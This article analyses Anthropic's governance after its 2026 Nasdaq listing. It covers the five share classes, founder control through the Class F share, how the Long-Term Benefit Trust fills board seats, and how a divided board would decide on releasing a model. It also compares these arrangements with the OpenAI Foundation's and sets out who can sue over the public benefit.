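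Outsiders had to piece together Anthropic's arrangements from an old charter and the company's own summaries until it publicly filed its Form S-1 on October 26, 2026, a filing reported in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO*. The final prospectus followed in November. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

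### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic separates voting from ownership more completely than Meta or Alphabet does. Two of its five share classes each consist of a single share that pays nothing and exists only for its vote. The table combines descriptions of the prospectus from NDTV Profit, thezvi and Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
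|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon; a public benefit fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing Class T directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
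| E | Employees other than the seven co-founders | Limited matters | No |

Class N shares keep Anthropic's business partners from voting in its elections. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Each stake would carry a large block of votes if it were held entirely as Class A shares. A Class N share becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unrelated buyer.

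The partners still have influence as suppliers. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. Delaying a model does not reduce those bills, so executives will feel pressure to release it even though neither supplier can vote.

The public benefit fund also receives Class N shares, which carry no votes, so taking over the fund would not help anyone control the company. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to the fund, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. That stake would be worth about $55 billion at the offer price.

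### What the founders' share can do

The Class F share always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. If the Class A shares carry *V* votes, the Class F share carries

(0.501 ÷ 0.499) × *V*, or about 1.004*V*.

When Anthropic issues more Class A shares, the founders' votes also increase. The founders can sell most of their shares, as long as enough founders keep a required minimum. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg would lose his majority of the votes if he sold enough of his shares.

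Seven people decide how to cast the vote: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote within Founder LLC, so any four control it on most matters (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*), though some decisions need a higher threshold. Four founders together own only about 13% of the Class A shares, based on the holdings listed by Financial Express.

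Each founder also has about 1.6% of the total votes through their own Class A shares, which they can vote as they like. If all seven agreed, they would have 50.1% plus 11.2%, or 61.3%.

The prospectus warns Class A buyers that they cannot change the outcome of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote", though their votes can matter when the founders disagree. If no instruction wins a majority of the founders, the Class F vote generally follows the Class A vote in proportion, provided enough shareholders take part. Suppose three founders want to re-elect a director, three do not, and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes go against the director, 60% of the Class F votes do too, and the director loses. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the case when it concludes that public shareholders have no voice at all. It notes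 that Anthropic declined to comment, citing the rules on what a company may say before a share sale.

This power covers the election of directors outside Class T, shareholder proposals and general matters such as a merger. It does not let the founders order a release, but they rarely need a shareholder vote to get the decision they want about a model, because two of them are directors and executives and the other five have senior roles at the company.

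On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required, and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' share makes this promise more credible because investors who dislike a delay cannot vote him out, but investors who think he has broken the promise cannot vote him out either.

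### What employees get from Class E

Class E goes to employees other than the seven co-founders, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi. Anthropic probably wanted staff to be able to give shares away without losing all their influence. Unlike in a staff ballot with one vote per person, an engineer who has pledged 100,000 shares would have about a hundred times as many Class E votes as one who has pledged 1,000, and an employee who has pledged nothing may have none.

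NDTV Profit describes the matters that Class E votes on as limited, and thezvi calls them special, but neither lists them. However, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which implies that Class E votes on at least some changes to the trust's powers. Employees can find out exactly what their votes can do by checking the charter for every clause that requires a Class E vote.

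Class E holders cannot stop or approve a release. They do not elect a director, so they cannot break a tie on the board. They could affect a release only indirectly, by helping the founders weaken the trust or refusing to help. A release decision would normally be made long before any vote on weakening the trust.

Share sales may matter more to staff in the next few months. The Tech Portal reports that lock-up agreements stop most holders from selling for up to 180 days after the listing, and the founders for up to 365. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Many of them will therefore have most of their wealth in stock they cannot sell until mid-May 2027, which gives them a reason to dislike any release delay shortly before that date.

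### Who fills the seven seats

Press reports differ on how many of Anthropic's seven directors the trust elects. The Tech Portal says four. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* says the trust elects three, the other shareholders elect three, and the trust nominates a seventh, whom the company can appoint or remove only with the consent of the board's nominating committee.

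Head Topics' text is a partly automated rewrite of news stories, which makes it a weak source by itself. But thezvi, who read the filing closely, also found that the Class T directors form a majority of the board and that one of their seats is "trickier". The two counts therefore seem to describe the same board. The trust can freely fill three of the four Class T seats but needs the nominating committee's agreement for the fourth.

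Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee, and Head Topics expects the founders to control it. The full board normally chooses its committees' members, so control of the committee could depend on the director whose appointment it has to approve. If the trust and the committee cannot agree on a candidate, the seat may stay empty.

It also matters who holds each seat. Anthropic said in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust were now a majority, but it did not clearly identify all four. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, tried to identify them in mid-2026. He first thought that the fourth was Chris Liddell, then decided that the company was more likely counting Daniela Amodei. He wrote before the S-1, and Jay Kreps, another trust appointee, left in May, so the seats may have changed since. If Amodei does hold the jointly controlled seat, the company's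 own president has the deciding vote between the two sides.

### If the board divides over a release

Suppose the three directors the trust elects freely want to hold back a model, and the three elected by shareholders want to release it. Under Delaware's default rule, a motion needs a majority of the directors present, which is four when six or seven attend. The table shows the outcome under Anthropic's usual rule, where management decides, and under the exception, where the board must approve a report that relies on marginal risk.

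| Seventh director | Votes to hold or release | Usual rule | When the board must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the trust's three | 4 to 3 | The board can stop the release | No approval |
| Sides with the shareholders' three | 3 to 4 | The release goes ahead | Approval, if the trust also agrees |
| Abstains, is absent, or the seat is empty | 3 to 3 | The release goes ahead | No approval |

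If the trust's three directors vote one way and three others vote the other way, the seventh director decides. The trust can be sure of stopping a release only in the rare case where it has its own right to refuse approval. Otherwise, its three directors need the vote of a director whom the trust did not choose alone.

Attendance can also change the result. If only five directors attend, three votes are enough. If two of the shareholders' directors missed an urgent meeting, the trust's three could stop a release without the seventh director's vote. The shareholders' three would have the same advantage if two of the trust's directors were absent. A board should therefore require four votes for any decision on a frontier model, however many directors attend.

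Directors do not have to vote in blocs. All seven owe the company the same duties, and an investor's representative may be as worried by a bad test result as the trust's nominees are. According to Kingston, one of the three directors elected by shareholders in mid-2026 was Yasmin Razavi, who does not work for Anthropic. The calculation is still useful because it shows who must be persuaded if the two groups disagree.

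The trust could replace a director who votes against its wishes, but only in the three seats it controls. The replacement would come too late to affect most launches, and the trust still could not count on more than three votes. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted by Head Topics, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic accountable on AI safety only up to a point.

### How Anthropic can change or end the trust

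Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust because it thought public benefit law was too weak. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law lets directors consider the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. The trustees therefore have no financial interest in the company, and they elect their own successors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the trust elected a gradually increasing number of directors because the founders did not want to hand over the board at once.

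The original design also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Critics have worried about this clause ever since, because trustees may be afraid to displease investors who can abolish the trust, and because Anthropic did not at first say how large the supermajority had to be.

In 2024, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on LessWrong, found that changing the trust's powers in the charter required both a special shareholder threshold and the votes of at least 75% of the board. On a board of five, that means four directors, so once the trust had elected three of the five, at least two of its own directors would have had to agree to the change. The post describes this as strong protection for the charter, but adds that the company might be able to weaken the trust by changing the separate agreement that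 governs it.

Anthropic responded to the criticism in 2023 by saying that the trust was an experiment, that the company needed a way to correct mistakes, and that the required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that during OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at his company. It also reports that Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so they would not count towards a supermajority. That answered the most obvious worry but did not identify which shareholders would count.

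The 2026 structure largely removes the danger from outside investors, because they cannot outvote the founders. But if thezvi is right that the founders and employees can overrule the trust, it creates a different danger, because the trust is supposed to check them. Staff who have pledged shares to charity may care more about the company's mission than other shareholders do. But at OpenAI in November 2023, most of the workforce sided with the chief executive against the board, so Anthropic's trustees cannot count on staff to protect them.

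The Standard reports that the prospectus also covers the possibility that the Class T share ends or is transferred to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission. The company says it wants to keep its long-term flexibility. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but those are easy to satisfy, so losing an independent trust would be serious even if the charter's purpose stayed the same.

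The trust also has to use its powers well while it has them. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined on October 21. His fellow trustees include the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the national security expert Richard Fontaine. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust, which is meant to have five members, according to Financial Express. Kingston thought in mid-2026 that the trustees' expertise covered foreign policy and economic disruption better than the risk of losing control of AI. Stubbs knows how to judge scientific evidence, but he is not an AI safety researcher either.

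The trust once had such a member, Paul Christiano, who was one of the five original trustees in 2023 and left the next year. He is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation.

### What happens when the founders leave

The founders' share is not permanent. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* relayed a report in September that the share would last while three of the seven kept a minimum number of shares. According to Libnanews, under the final prospectus, if there are fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, Anthropic takes back the share after another 450 days without paying for it. Founder control could therefore continue for about a year and a half after five of the seven had left or sold too much. Dissolving Founder LLC could also end it.

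Class E ends at the same time, so employees would lose their limited votes just as the founders lost their influence. It therefore can't be relied on as a lasting way to represent staff.

Class A shareholders would then elect the directors outside Class T, and the trust would keep its own appointment rights. The trust would be in a stronger position because no single holder would dominate the remaining seats. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. But investors might also find it easier to build a majority for changing the trust, depending on which votes the charter requires by then.

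The board would split into three groups serving three-year terms to slow down such a takeover, The Standard reports. Shareholders would vote on only about a third of the seats each year. Delaware's default rule also lets them remove directors with staggered terms only for cause, such as serious misconduct. This would protect directors who held back a profitable model, but it would equally protect those who ignored a dangerous one.

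### OpenAI's foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trust. It appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. When the restructuring took effect in October 2025, the foundation owned about 26% of the company. Microsoft owned about 27% but had no right to choose a director. Employees and other investors owned the rest.

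The foundation's power to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake. If OpenAI sold new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company, a 26% stake would fall to 23.4%, and the foundation would still choose the whole board. The foundation is also entitled to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. This gives it another reason to want the company to grow, whereas Anthropic's trustees gain nothing from a higher share price.

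If management ignored an order from the foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the foundation could dismiss the company's directors. The overlap between the two boards weakens this power, because most of the people voting would be deciding whether to dismiss themselves. None of the publicly named trustees of Anthropic's trust is on Anthropic's board, so they can judge its directors from outside.

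State attorneys general are generally responsible for enforcing a charity's purpose, and OpenAI's October 2025 terms include specific promises that the attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce. An attorney general who finds that the OpenAI foundation has let its oversight lapse can demand documents and go to court. Anthropic is not known to have a comparable agreement with any public official.

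Attorneys general have many other duties, though, and mostly know only what a company discloses. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack shows that its attorney general is willing to sue OpenAI. He sued four months after the attack, which is quick for a lawsuit but too slow to help decide whether to release a model.

OpenAI has also begun preparing for a listing. In June 2026 it said it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, in an announcement quoted in *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a page from the investment research vendor AllMind. In July it added the two chief executives from finance to both boards. As with Anthropic, a stock exchange would probably treat OpenAI as a controlled company and exempt it from some rules on independent directors. OpenAI would have less use for the exemption because it has already promised California a majority of independent directors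 and a fully independent nominating committee.

A public filing would probably have to describe the contract that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over safety and security. Investors and staff could then see which decisions need the committee's approval, and what happens if management goes ahead without it.

### Who can sue over the public benefit

Shareholders can sue the directors of either company for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law requires those suing to own, together, at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

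The Free Press Journal reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion before it listed. The threshold was then

0.02 × $965 billion = $19.3 billion.

Listing reduced it to $2 million, which is 9,650 times less.

OpenAI is still private. At the $852 billion valuation it announced in March, the threshold would be about $17 billion. The foundation, Microsoft and perhaps a few other large investors can meet it, but an ordinary employee cannot.

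The section's 2% threshold is based on shares rather than votes, so Amazon and Google could probably sue Anthropic's directors even though their Class N shares are non-voting. The trust probably could not, since its one Class T share is far less than 2% of the total and has no market value. It would have to act by replacing directors.

Some Anthropic employees presumably own $2 million of vested shares, and others could combine their holdings to reach the threshold. Ordinary shares may therefore give staff a better legal tool than Class E shares do. A safety researcher could argue that the directors never looked at the evidence of harm to the public. But an investor, who would usually have more money for lawyers, could use the same section to argue that the directors gave too little weight to profit when they delayed a release.

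Either case would be hard to win, because the law protects informed and disinterested directors. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told La Nación that the real test will come when the public benefit conflicts with profit. The other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller and do not have to decide whether a product could cause a catastrophe.

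Gadinis uses Elon Musk's bid for Twitter to show where the legal form could matter. Twitter's directors would have found his high offer hard to refuse, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered the public. Anthropic may not need this protection for a long time, because four founders can already defeat an unwanted merger that goes to a shareholder vote.

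### The two structures compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The trust fills three seats alone and a fourth with the nominating committee's consent; the founders control the vote on the other three | The foundation appoints all the directors |
| Removal | The trust can remove three directors alone; the founders' votes decide the removal of those elected by shareholders | The foundation can remove any director, but most of its own directors sit on the same board |
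| Information | The trust receives Risk Reports and can demand an outside review | Directors on both boards see the company's papers; Kolter and Christiano attend as observers |
| Enforcement | Shareholders with $2 million in shares can sue over the public benefit | Two attorneys general can enforce the 2025 terms; only very large shareholders can sue over the balance |
| Employee voice | Class E votes on limited matters, none of them a release | No formal vote |

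Anthropic's trustees are more independent of management than the directors of OpenAI's foundation, but they have fewer powers over a release. The foundation can remove the company's whole board and has a committee that can stop a launch, but most of the people who hold these powers are also directors of the company. A better arrangement would combine the trust's separate membership with the foundation's authority. The trustees would need their own staff, since people outside a company learn less about its models.

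Each company could also fix its existing structure instead of replacing it. Anthropic could let the trust fill the seventh seat on its own, which would give the trust four votes that do not depend on the founders. OpenAI could appoint more foundation directors who do not sit on the operating company's board, until such directors were a majority.
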